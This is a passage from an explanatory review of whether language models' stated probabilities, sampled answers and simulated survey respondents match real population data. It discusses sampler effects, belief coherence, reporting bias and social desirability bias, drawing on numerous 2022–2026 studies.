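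They propose a weighted average of the two distributions, which keeps most of the stated spread but usually has the same top answer as the next-token probabilities. Across six models, this raised agreement on the top answer from 72% to 96%, but it also raised the total variation distance from the surveys from 0.29 to 0.34. The average may be a useful compromise for a simulation, but it measures neither what the model states nor what it does. Their other suggestion, to report both the distance from the survey and how often the top answers agree, is easier to interpret.

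### A majority reversed by the sampler

The clearest case of a reversal caused by sampling comes partly from the program that turns probabilities into text. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, in any order rather than from left to right.

The researchers measured LLaDA-8B's probabilities for a short story about a manager while every position was still blank. At the position most likely to hold a gendered pronoun, the model gave female pronouns 66% of the combined probability of female and male pronouns. When it wrote the stories with its default sampler, only 21% of the managers were women.

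In each round, the sampler draws a word for every blank, keeps the words with the highest probabilities, and turns the rest back into blanks. Suppose that "he" has a probability of 60% at some position and "she" 40%. The sampler is more likely to discard a "she" than a "he" and draw again later, because "she" has the lower probability. "She" therefore ends up in the text less than 40% of the time. Che and colleagues estimate that this rule multiplies the odds of LLaDA's more probable pronoun by about 2.3, which would lower the 40% in this example to 22%.

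The rule alone can't explain the result for managers. It favours the more probable pronoun, which was "she" at the start, so it should have raised "she" from 66% to about 82%.

The missing step is that LLaDA's sampler first fills in the positions with the most probable words, and those words tend to suggest a man before any pronoun appears. In stories where the initial probability was between 40% and 60%, the female share at the pronoun's position fell by an average of 22 points before the first pronoun was in place. Once "he" is the more probable word, the rule for keeping words makes the sampler more likely to keep it.

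To check that the early words were responsible, the researchers stopped stories just before the first gendered word and then finished all of them in random order. Among stories with balanced initial probabilities, those that had begun with the most probable words had male protagonists 69% of the time, compared with 49% for those that had begun in random order.

Across 60 occupations, they fitted the relationship

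log-odds of the written share = α + β × log-odds of the encoded share

where both shares are of women. Exact sampling would give an α of 0 and a β of 1. For LLaDA's default sampler, β was 1.80, which pushes shares away from 50%, and α was −0.79, which pushes them towards men. With these values, an occupation needs an encoded share of about 61% women to come out even, so a smaller female majority would typically become a male one. Managers, at 66%, would be expected to come out at about 60% women. The 21% is therefore an extreme case, even for this sampler.

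The rule for keeping words and the sampling temperature both steepen the slope. The stories used a temperature of 0.5, which, like the rule, favours the more probable word. Changing the rule to ignore which word the sampler had drawn lowered β only to 1.53. The rule matters much more at a temperature of 1, where the same change lowered β from 1.73 to 0.76.

The positive slope also means that occupations with a higher encoded share of women still generally had more women in the stories. The sampler exaggerated the differences between occupations, and in some occupations it reversed which gender was the majority.

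All of this depends on whether the 66% accurately reflects what LLaDA encodes. Che and colleagues checked their readings by sampling stories in a way that should reproduce the model's probabilities exactly. They used a temperature of 1, filled one blank at a time, and chose each position before drawing its word. They sampled 120 stories for each of 60 occupations and compared the female share of pronouns in the stories with the share in the initial probabilities. The rank correlation was 0.97, and the average error was 4.9 points, compared with 3.2 expected from chance. The initial probabilities overstated the female share by 2.6 points. Filling the blanks in random order or most-probable-first gave the same results, as expected if the model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Exact sampling is useful here as a check but not for producing readable stories, because the text was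 poor and most of LLaDA's stories at this temperature contained stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

An ordinary model has no such gap at a temperature of 1. The program draws each word once from the model's probabilities and keeps it, so the finished stories are exact samples from the model. Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary model, wrote about women in 79% of its stories at a temperature of 1 and in 82% when the program always took the most probable word.

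GPT-4o is also an ordinary model, and its 200 identical answers matched its probabilities, which were almost entirely on A. Its failure was that it could state a 70/30 split in one reply but did not assign those probabilities when it had to answer. In LLaDA, by contrast, the text does not match the probabilities.

### Opinion knowledge inside the model

If instruction tuning distorts a model's answers, researchers can try to bypass them with a probe. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and converts the result into next-token probabilities. A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict something from the numbers between layers.

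*What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, ICLR 2026) used this approach for 22 demographic groups. The information recovered from inside the models matched human answers 52% to 66% better than the next-token outputs did. This information appeared quickly in the middle layers, and the study traced its loss to the final conversion into token probabilities.

That is a large improvement, but over a weak starting point. Meister and colleagues found that when they asked Llama 3 70B to state a distribution, its answer had 51% less error than its next-token probabilities. The two studies used different measures and data, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better, but asking the model may recover much of what a probe does.

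Researchers train a probe on survey answers, so some of its accuracy may come from that training instead of from the model. Another result from Jahanparast and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They found features inside the model that respond to particular groups, and altering these features moved the model's answers closer to those groups' answers or further away. The model was therefore using the information, even though its ordinary answers revealed little of it.

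### Models trained on human behaviour

Models built to imitate people can show the opposite pattern. *BehaviorBench* (June 2026, with later additions) compares 20 models on personality surveys and economic games. It divides the standard deviation of each model's answers by that of people's answers, so a score of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's. The leading general-purpose models scored from 0.53 (Claude Opus 5) to 0.70 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Centaur-70B, a version of Llama that researchers trained further on psychology experiments, scored 0.93.

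Centaur's simulated answers ranked second for matching the distribution of human answers, but only 18th for predicting what particular people would do. For instance, when the prompt gave a person's demographics, Centaur predicted 25% of answers to personality questions correctly, compared with 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Centaur's overall distribution of answers was half as far from the real one as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

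Predicting individuals and reproducing the group are conflicting aims, even for a model that knows the group's exact rate. Suppose 40% of graduates volunteer and the model knows nothing else about them. Always predicting "no" is right 60% of the time. Saying "yes" at random for 40% of graduates matches the group's rate but is right about only 52% of individuals (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). A low rank on predicting individuals therefore doesn't prove that a model samples badly. Random noise also adds variety, so a model can show the right amount of variety and still sample badly.

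*BehaviorBench* further trained Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 650,000 examples of human behaviour that were not in the test. This improved the models' distributions by 46% to 63% and their predictions of individuals by 4% to 12%. Such training can therefore restore some of the variety that instruction-tuned models lack, at least for the kinds of behaviour it covers.

### Which figure to report

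The stated distribution is usually the best simple measure of what a model has learned about a population, and next-token probabilities are a useful second one. If both measures reverse an association that is clear in the survey, that is much stronger evidence that the model encodes the wrong relationship than if only its simulated respondents reverse it. Researchers should report the spread and the top answer as well as the distance from the survey, so that readers don't mistake a flat guess for knowledge.

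A claim about effects on users should rest on how often outputs occur under the conditions users meet. Someone who reads LLaDA's stories about managers sees women in 21% of them, whatever the initial probabilities were. The measurement should use the product's own instructions, temperature and sampler. For a diffusion model, Che and colleagues also recommend reporting the rule for keeping words and the number of tokens filled in per round, because LLaDA's male share in balanced stories rose from 55% with one token per round to 80% with four.

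Whether a model's stated probabilities or its sampled answers matter more to users depends on what they ask for. The woman who asks a chatbot for the probability that she has diabetes receives a stated figure, so the stated probability matters to her. A company that buys simulated respondents receives sampled answers, which may be poor even if the same model states the distribution well. The company should ask the seller for the results of repeated calls with the same profile.

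An auditor who finds a biased output needs to measure both the model's stated figures and its sampled outputs to decide what to fix. If the stated figures are accurate and the outputs aren't, a different sampler or an external random draw may be enough. If the stated figures are also wrong, changing the sampling method won't correct them.

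## Are the answers consistent enough to be called beliefs?

A model may give one figure for a group, produce another when it answers as members of the group, and imply a third when a researcher reverses the question. Saying that the model "believes" graduates volunteer less than other people suggests that all these answers come from one view of the population. Researchers can test whether they do, but disagree about how much consistency the word "believes" requires.

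### Standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for counting a representation inside a model as a belief. The representation is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that a probe can read as confidence that a sentence is true.

- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on questions that the model should be able to answer.
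- Coherence: the readings roughly obey logic and probability theory, and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change them.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the pattern works for different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the pattern when it produces its output.

A representation can meet the four conditions to different degrees, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model partly because the usual way to measure people's beliefs, offering them bets, doesn't work on a program that can't be paid.

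No single standard is enough to show that a model's answers are beliefs. Accuracy alone is too weak. An earlier study examined a probe that other researchers had trained to separate true sentences from false ones. The probe was over 80% accurate on common facts stated without negation, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% after sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" were added. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a probe could be tracking "most Westerners believe this", which can follow much the same logical rules as "this is true".

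The Westerners example raises a difficulty for population figures. A model that puts volunteering among graduates at 40% may only be repeating what people tend to assume about graduates. Its answers can still be coherent, and they will also be accurate where the assumption is correct. We can tell whether the answers follow common assumptions or the facts only where the two differ. In one such case, word embeddings matched people's stereotypes about occupations more closely than the real proportions. Persona prompting adds a further complication, because the answers a model gives while playing a graduate are weak evidence of its own beliefs.

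Some sceptics reject the word "belief" altogether. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. A model could likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. This reply removes an argument against belief but gives no evidence that models have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have no suitable representation.

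On a looser, "interpretationist" view, a system has a belief if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief, whatever is inside it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use this as a practical test without taking a position on the philosophical question. They point out that people also contradict themselves when someone rewords a problem, so having beliefs can't require perfect consistency.

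The looser usage of "belief" is enough for most comparisons with surveys, because we can test whether a model's figure for graduates predicts its other answers about graduates without settling whether the model has a mind. But those other answers do have to be consistent with the figure. To count as believing that one group has more of an outcome than another, a model should at least rank the two groups the same way when the question is reworded and when it is reversed.

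### Turning the question around

For two yes-or-no variables, reversing the question can't change the direction of a real association. Let X be having a degree and Y volunteering. Write p₁₁ for the share of adults with a degree who volunteer, counted among all adults, p₁₀ for those with a degree who don't, p₀₁ for volunteers without a degree, and p₀₀ for everyone else. Then

P(Y=1 | X=1) − P(Y=1 | X=0) = (p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁) / [P(X=1) P(X=0)]

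P(X=1 | Y=1) − P(X=1 | Y=0) = (p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁) / [P(Y=1) P(Y=0)]

Both fractions have the same numerator, and their denominators are always positive, so the two differences have the same sign. If graduates are more likely than others to volunteer, volunteers must be more likely than others to be graduates. The two differences can be different sizes, but the odds ratio, p₁₁p₀₀ / p₁₀p₀₁, is the same in both directions.

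The table uses the invented volunteering survey, with everyone who lacks a degree in one group, and an invented model.

| | Survey | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates who volunteer | 40% | 40% |
| Non-graduates who volunteer | 24% | 24% |
| Volunteers with a degree | 41% | 20% |
| Non-volunteers with a degree | 25% | 34% |

Either half of the model's column is possible by itself, but no population could produce both, so the model encodes no single joint distribution of education and volunteering. A researcher who asked only about graduates would report a perfect match, while one who asked only about volunteers would report that the model "reverses the association".

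This test needs no survey, so a researcher can use it on relationships that no survey has measured. As in a comparison with a survey, the two questions must concern the same people, and both differences must be clearly nonzero. If there is a third answer such as "don't know", the researcher should first merge the answers into two, because the sign can otherwise depend on which answers are compared. Comparing the odds ratios is stricter than comparing the signs, since ratios of 2 in one direction and 9 in the other give the same sign but are still inconsistent.

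A model's answers can be consistent but wrong. If a model reverses the real association in both directions, we have more reason to say it holds a false belief than if it makes the error in only one direction.

### Two orders, two populations

In November 2026 Wu and Xiao ran a related check on version 1.14.0 of Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each answer option. They used 20 two-option questions from Pew surveys conducted between 2017 and 2021.

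Programs that simulate respondents often build a person one answer at a time, using the earlier answers to predict the later ones. After a first answer A, there are two ways to add B and C:

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B)

P(A) × P(C | A) × P(B | A, C)

If the probabilities come from one joint distribution, both products are equal for every combination of answers. Jev's products differed in both cases that Wu and Xiao tested. In the first case, A was whether the person owned investments, B was credit-card debt and C was a car loan. The two orders produced populations with a TV distance of 8.8%. In the second case, about opinions on race, the distance was 11.9%.

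The effect of question order on real people's answers doesn't explain Jev's inconsistency, because every prompt asked about answers that a respondent had already recorded. Random variation in Jev's output is unlikely to explain it either. Wu and Xiao collected three responses to each prompt, and the distance was at least 6.5% for the financial questions and 8.6% for the race questions, whichever responses they combined.

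The distance also sets a minimum for the error. Call the two generated distributions P and Q, the true distribution H, and the distance between P and Q D. Going from P to Q by way of H can't be shorter than going directly, so

D ≤ TV(P, H) + TV(H, Q)

Two numbers that add up to at least D can't both be below D/2, so the answer from at least one order must be off by D/2 or more, whatever the truth is. This minimum error is 4.4% for the financial questions and 6.0% for the race questions.

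The actual errors on the race questions were 30.7% and 24.2%, so the bound captured only a small part of the error. A small D would not mean the errors were small, either. When Wu and Xiao predicted B and C separately from A, the order could not affect the result, but the result for race still differed from the survey by 23.1%.

Jev's estimates could also be accurate for the population overall but badly wrong for a group within it. One question asked whether men and women are basically similar or different in what they are good at in the workplace. Jev estimated that 61.3% would choose "similar", close to the survey's 63.3%. Among women who said that having traditional values described them well, the share was 62.4% in the survey and 19.7% in Jev's estimate. Among other women, it was 72.7% in the survey and 84.7% in Jev's estimate. Jev correctly estimated a lower share for the first group,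 but the gap between the groups was 65 points in its estimates and about 10 in the survey.

Jev's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. The survey's shares imply that roughly three quarters of respondents described themselves as traditional. Weighted by that mix, Jev's figures for the separate groups average about 34%, far below the 61.3% it gave for everyone. The two would match if only about a third of people were traditional. Wu and Xiao do not report asking Jev for that share, so its answers may contradict each other, or it may have underestimated how common traditional values are.

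Of the 13 associations that Wu and Xiao examined, 12 had the same direction in Jev as in the survey, and one was too weak in Jev to count. The strengths of the associations were much less reliable. For example, the odds ratio between credit-card debt and a car loan was 3.3 in the survey but 1.7 in Jev's simulated population, where 16.1% of people had both debts, compared with 28.0% in the survey. The results cover only selected questions and one version of one model, so they can't show how often such problems occur.

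### Probabilities that should add up

Contradictions also appear in questions about ordinary events. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. They asked separately for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other. By the rules of probability,

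P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' answers to sums like this one, with more positive than negative terms, tended to be above zero. The excess grew with the number of extra positive terms, as it does in people. Larger models had smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models behave as if they mixed each estimate with a prior assumption that pulls it towards 50%. For example, if each judgment is 0.8 times the underlying probability plus 10 percentage points, underlying values of 30% for A, 20% for B without A and 50% for A or B become 34%, 26% and 50%. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 60%.

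This kind of incoherence has little effect on the direction of an association. Under the same rule, group shares of 40% and 20% become 42% and 26%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but it can't reverse. A model whose answers break the rules of probability can therefore still be a reasonable guide to which group has more of something.

The best recent models are much more consistent, at least when the prompt supplies the evidence. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the law of total probability, which for volunteering is

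P(volunteers) = P(graduate) × P(volunteers | graduate) + P(non-graduate) × P(volunteers | non-graduate)

The problems were about things like which of three faults a machine had, given an inspection log. Each model answered the parts of a problem in separate conversations. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were 1.5 percentage points away from the values implied by its other answers, and Claude Opus 5.5's were 1.9 points away. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least consistent, with a gap equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%.

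Some inconsistency comes only from wording. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but when Potash asked the questions in three wordings, most of GLM's gap changed with the wording, while much of Gemini's remained. Averaging over wordings would therefore reduce GLM's gap more. In all seven models, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is automatic, since two answers that disagree can't both be right. Still, a researcher without a survey can use the gaps to identify some unreliable figures.

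Potash designed the problems so that models couldn't answer from memory. The results therefore show that the best models can reason consistently from evidence they are given. What they learned in training about graduates or diabetes may be less consistent.

### Opinions that should go together

A person's view on one issue often helps predict their view on another. A simulated population should reproduce both these patterns and the share of people who hold each view.

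Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested this with Phi-3 Mini, a small model from 2024, and the World Values Survey. They simulated ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. For each pair of questions, they calculated the correlation between average answers across the ten groups, then compared the model's correlations with the survey's. The correlations from two random halves of the survey agreed almost perfectly, at 0.999. With persona prompting, the model's correlations agreed with the survey's at 0.158. A version further trained on Reddit posts by members of each group matched the answers to individual questions better, but its correlations agreed with the survey's at only 0.090.

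Those scores are poor, but even a high score would not show that each simulated person's answers fit together. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, prove that the measure ignores how answers combine within a person. It uses only group averages, so shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a group would not change the score. In their test, a program scored 0.994 by drawing every answer independently, based on the real share of the group giving each response, even though this combined each simulated person's opinions at random.

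Kumagae and Kaneko therefore compare whole respondents. For each real person, they measure the distance to the simulated person with the most similar answers to 100 questions, and the distance to the nearest other real person. They then divide the 95th percentile of the first distance by the 95th percentile of the second. A fresh sample of real people scores 1.00, and higher scores mean that the simulation leaves out some kinds of people.

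| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, with each question's shares corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Independent draws from the real shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model of pairs of answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The six models, which included GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B, did worse than random assortments. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the statistical methods used the real answers. After Kumagae and Kaneko gave the language models the correct share for every answer, the models did slightly better than independent draws, so the relationships in their answers carried some information. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as independent draws on the election survey, and no language model matched the statistical model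 of pairs.

The models failed in different ways. Llama's simulated people clustered around typical respondents and left out unusual ones. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano and two other models also produced combinations of answers that were unusually far from those of any real person.

Models also commonly link opinions too tightly. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes. One underlying dimension explained much more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's, and the models missed weaker patterns that cut across it. Holding demographic traits constant also weakened the links between opinions far more in the models than in people, whose opinions are more mixed than their demographics would suggest. This fits the models' tendency to exaggerate group differences.

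The way a researcher requests the answers can make them correlate even more strongly. To save time, some studies have a model write many respondents in one reply, so it generates each new person's answers with the earlier people's answers in its context. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, used 2,000 profiles from the European Social Survey to compare one person per reply with ten. With ten, the average error in 171 correlations was 48–58% higher for Qwen3.8 27B and 114–127% higher for Llama 3.3 70B. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.19 among real people, compared with 0.36 in Llama's answers with one person per reply and 0.60 with ten. The correlations stayed in roughly the right order of strength, so most of the added error came from exaggerating how strong they were.

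Robinson also showed that earlier answers can reverse the relationship between two variables in the answers a model writes. The model received nine people's completed answers and wrote a tenth person's. All ten people had the same demographic profile. When the heavier people among the nine sat for longer each day, the correlation between weight and sitting time across the people Qwen wrote was 0.96. When Robinson re-paired the same values so that heavier people sat for less time, the correlation fell to −0.67. For Llama, it fell from 0.84 to −0.33.

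Nine people with such a neat pattern are a strong hint, and the model may have treated them as instructions about the data to produce. Even so, someone with a settled view of how weight and sitting time are related would be unlikely to reverse it on that evidence. A researcher who found a reversed correlation in batched data would have to rule out this cause before attributing the correlation to what the model had learned.

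A model's figure doesn't show how firmly the model holds it. Li, Wu and colleagues measured this firmness with coin tosses in nine open models (*Same Answer, Different Future*, 2026). They showed each model 64 tosses, either as a list or as a count of heads and tails, then added new tosses and measured how far its estimate moved. An ideal reasoner would give the original evidence the weight of 64 tosses in both forms. The models gave the list the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the count the weight of 9 to 151, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The same may apply to population statistics. Two models that both estimate that 40% of graduates volunteer could react very differently to a prompt that mentions a few graduates who don't.

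### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder found more consistency when they looked at decisions. In one of their three settings, screening for chronic kidney disease, they gave nine models the age, sex, race, education, blood pressure history and other details of patients from a US health survey. Each model answered 16 separate prompts about each patient, three about how likely the disease was and 13 about a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet that the patient had the disease. The other settings were the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

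If a model acts on a belief, a single number should account for all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder call that number z, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and assume for each decision j that

log-odds of "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds of z

Each decision has its own α and β, but β must be positive so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated z for a new patient from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

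For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference. In the best models, the improvement over chance from using the stated probability alone was over 90% of the improvement from using all the other answers together. This is a good reason to ask models for a probability.

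The best models also acted on their stated probabilities roughly as instructed. The same cutoff can be described as a rule to screen at a probability of one third, a bet that wins two points or loses one, or a warning that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder compared, used cutoffs close to the instructed ones under all three descriptions, while the small Gemma 3 4B used cutoffs that varied with the description.

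This is the best evidence here for the looser use of "belief", and it comes close to testing uniformity and use from the outside. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could still have doubts. A model that consistently reported what a typical doctor would think would also pass. So would a model with a consistent but false idea of who gets kidney disease, because the test compares its answers with each other. Since z summarises everything about a patient, a model could also do well overall and still be inconsistent about one characteristic, such as education.

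Even a consistent model may not have one belief across all conversations. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five times, then drew five probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Some philosophers therefore attribute beliefs to a single conversation, or to a persona, instead of to the model as a whole. Researchers who want to describe the model as a whole should use many new conversations, because repeating a question within one conversation will make the answers look more settled than they are.

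### Different cues for the same group

A belief about a group should also apply no matter how a prompt identifies the group. *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts asked for medical, salary or legal advice and signalled the user's race in one of four ways: a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation from a real user, or an explicit label such as "Black male".

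Tonneau and colleagues measured how far each cue shifted the answers, compared with the same prompts without a cue. Interchangeable cues would shift the same answers in the same way. Different lists of Black-associated names did, with a correlation of about 0.99. Names and explicit labels agreed fairly well, at 0.84, but dialect had an average correlation of only 0.49 with the other cues.

The type of cue made more difference than the race it signalled. Correlations averaged 0.98 between Black and white users with the same cue, but 0.66 between different cues for the same race. Some of the similarity between Black and white users probably comes from the format, because adding a name or an old conversation changes the prompt in much the same way for both groups. But the direction of the racial difference also varied with the cue. GPT-5.2's legal advice seemed more favourable to Black users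 with some cues and to white users with others.

One reason is that a model often fails to identify the group. Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama to guess each user's race. It identified Black users 99.4% of the time from an explicit label, about 15% of the time from dialect, 5% to 12% from a name and less than 2% from an earlier conversation. Cues also carry other information. The earlier conversations raised the prompt's reading level by four to five school grades, and reading level affected the advice independently of race.

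These results concern how models treat users, so they don't show that models encode contradictory beliefs about Black and white Americans. A model may associate a group with an outcome but not apply that association to someone it hasn't identified as a member. Explicit labels are usually the closest match to survey data, since surveys normally classify people by the race or sex they report. An auditor who wants to know what happens to real users should also test names, dialect and other natural cues, and report the direction separately for each.

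## What explains a mismatch, and what does a match prove?

When a model and a survey give different figures for the same people in the same year, the cause could be the text the model learned from, the later training that made it an assistant, or a broad assumption about a country or group used in place of detailed knowledge. Researchers can often tell these causes apart because they produce different patterns of error. Agreement needs checking too, because a model can match a survey by repeating a published table.

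### Text over-reports the unusual

People tend to write down what seems worth mentioning. Motorcycle crashes may be more common than plane crashes, but news text mentions plane crashes far more often. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) takes this example from Gordon and Van Durme, who described this reporting bias in 2013. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), text under-represents likely events and over-represents unlikely ones.

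Writers may mention people with an outcome more or less readily than people without it. This reporting bias changes the direction of a group difference only if it differs between the groups, as with non-response in a survey.

Suppose 40% of graduates and 24% of other adults volunteer. Writers describing graduates mention volunteers and non-volunteers equally readily. When they describe people without a degree, they find volunteering more surprising, so they mention volunteers three times as readily as non-volunteers. In the resulting text, 40% of graduates volunteer, compared with about 49% of everyone else, so a model that learned the text perfectly would reverse the real association. Seshadri and colleagues found this kind of uneven reporting in web captions, which stated a person's gender more often when it was unusual for the job.

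The most direct way to find the cause of a mismatch is to compare the model with its training text as well as with the survey. If the model matches the text and both differ from the survey, the text is the likely cause. Few developers publish their training text, so researchers have mostly looked at whether the mismatch shrinks as models grow. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colours of objects. Earlier studies had found that small models such as GPT-2 amplified reporting bias, but the results for GPT-3 and Google's PaLM suggested that very large models can overcome some of it.

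Colour may be an easy case because a model can learn "yellow" from other objects and combine it with "banana", even though "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana". *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, points out that this doesn't work for ideas such as "before", because the time before a game looks nothing like the time before an exam. Population shares may be closer to this harder case, since people seldom write about those who did not volunteer, but neither study tested population shares.

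Correcting the proportions in skewed text may not be enough to fix a mismatch, at least for small models. The drug-use stories that Plečko and colleagues used for training had the right proportions but brought no consistent gain. A second set of 2,500 stories, about respondents to a health survey, did no better. On ten tasks with one conditioning variable, Llama 3 8B's stated probabilities improved on four and fell to a score of zero on one, while Mistral 7B's improved on one and got worse on three.

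Reporting bias should make a model overstate rare outcomes, but whether the model does so depends on how the researcher asks. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, had five models each simulate up to 500 Americans and select the life events that applied to each person. None of the simulated people had married, had a child or been a victim of a crime, although 2.5% to 3.9% of real respondents reported each of these. In two models, nobody had visited an emergency room, compared with 22% in reality. When Doudkin instead asked for the probability of each event, the models gave every event some probability and tended to slightly overstate the rare ones. If a model overstates a rare outcome under only one method, that is therefore weak evidence of reporting bias.

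### Some groups write less

A model may also know less about people who wrote little of its training text. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, studied this by looking at how fast models improve. They first tested 85 models of up to 12 billion parameters, which shared a design and a source of web text but were trained with different amounts of computation. The models predicted answers to the World Values Survey in 17 countries and territories, for groups defined by seven characteristics, including country, age, education and religiosity. Error fell steadily as training computation increased.

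The researchers then tested 35 larger base models, with up to 70 billion parameters. Predictions improved quickly with scale for populations that are well represented in English web text, and more slowly for others. A model's scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests were also a poorer guide to how well it predicted the opinions of under-represented groups.

We would expect this pattern if missing text caused the errors, but comparing populations can't isolate the cause. Places with little English text also differ in how the survey was translated and in how closely local opinion resembles opinion elsewhere. A cleaner test would add text from one group to the training data and change nothing else.

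We also can't predict which way a model will be wrong just from knowing that text is missing. If the model fills the gap with what it learned about better-documented groups, its error will depend on how those groups differ from the one in question. It may even be right by luck, as OLMo was when its evenly spread answers resembled those of Mongolians.

### Socially desirable answers

Developers train assistants to avoid offensive and prejudiced statements. This training could make simulated people more tolerant and generous than real ones, an error known as social desirability bias. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, looked for this bias in three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini). Each model answered ten questions from the 2020 ANES, the American election survey, for 5,441 invented profiles.

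The researchers first labelled the answer options by social desirability. On government help with the cost of health insurance, for example, they classed "increase" as socially desirable, "decrease" as undesirable and "no change" as safe. They then measured a signed gap, which is positive when the model favours the desirable answer more than people do. The models' answers were concentrated too heavily on the desirable options.

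They also tried to reduce the gap by changing the prompt. Asking in more neutral language what "this respondent" would think brought two of the three models closer to the survey. Telling the models to be sincere or to think analytically had no systematic benefit. However, when the researchers treated the ten questions as a sample of possible questions, most of the improvements were too inconsistent across the questions to generalise. The clearest exception was switching to the third person without other changes, which reliably reduced the gap for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini.

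On every question where the researchers could identify a desirable answer, it was also the more left-wing one. A model that leaned left for some other reason would therefore produce much the same gap. Questions on which left and right agree would separate the two explanations, but the two sides came close to agreeing on only two of the ten, those on drug addiction and gender roles. The study can't show that instruction tuning caused the gap, because it included no base models.

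Plečko and colleagues compare base and tuned models on their 94 tasks with several variables. In all five model families with both versions available, the tuned model scored at least as well on average as the base model. Tuning raised a number of tasks from zero to a positive score, and less often made a task worse, mainly for DeepSeek and Gemma 3. This is evidence against tuning as the cause of the low scores on that benchmark. It is weaker evidence about opinions, because the tasks concern topics such as diabetes, insurance and home ownership, which have less of an approved answer. Scores also can't fall below zero, so the comparison would miss any harm on tasks where the base model had already scored zero.

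Their check on debiasing has a similar limit. It found slightly lower scores on tasks that mention race or sex, but those tasks also differ from the others in subject and difficulty, which could hide an effect of debiasing or mimic one. It would be more informative to test whether tuning lowers scores specifically on those tasks.

Newer models don't all err toward the socially approved answer. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict the answers of 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey. Of these respondents, 4% disagreed that vaccines are safe. GPT-5.4 mini predicted that none would disagree, which fits social desirability bias if "safe" is the approved answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree.

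Claude's errors also averaged 1.6 steps on the five-point scale for Republicans, compared with 0.6 for Democrats. An exaggerated idea of how Republicans feel about vaccines would explain this better than a preference for socially approved answers. Social desirability may still be part of the explanation for GPT-5.4 mini, so researchers need to look for the cause of each model's errors separately.

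### When the country's name does most of the work

A model can also apply one set of expectations to everyone who lives in a country. Wang (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B for this in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, using 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries.

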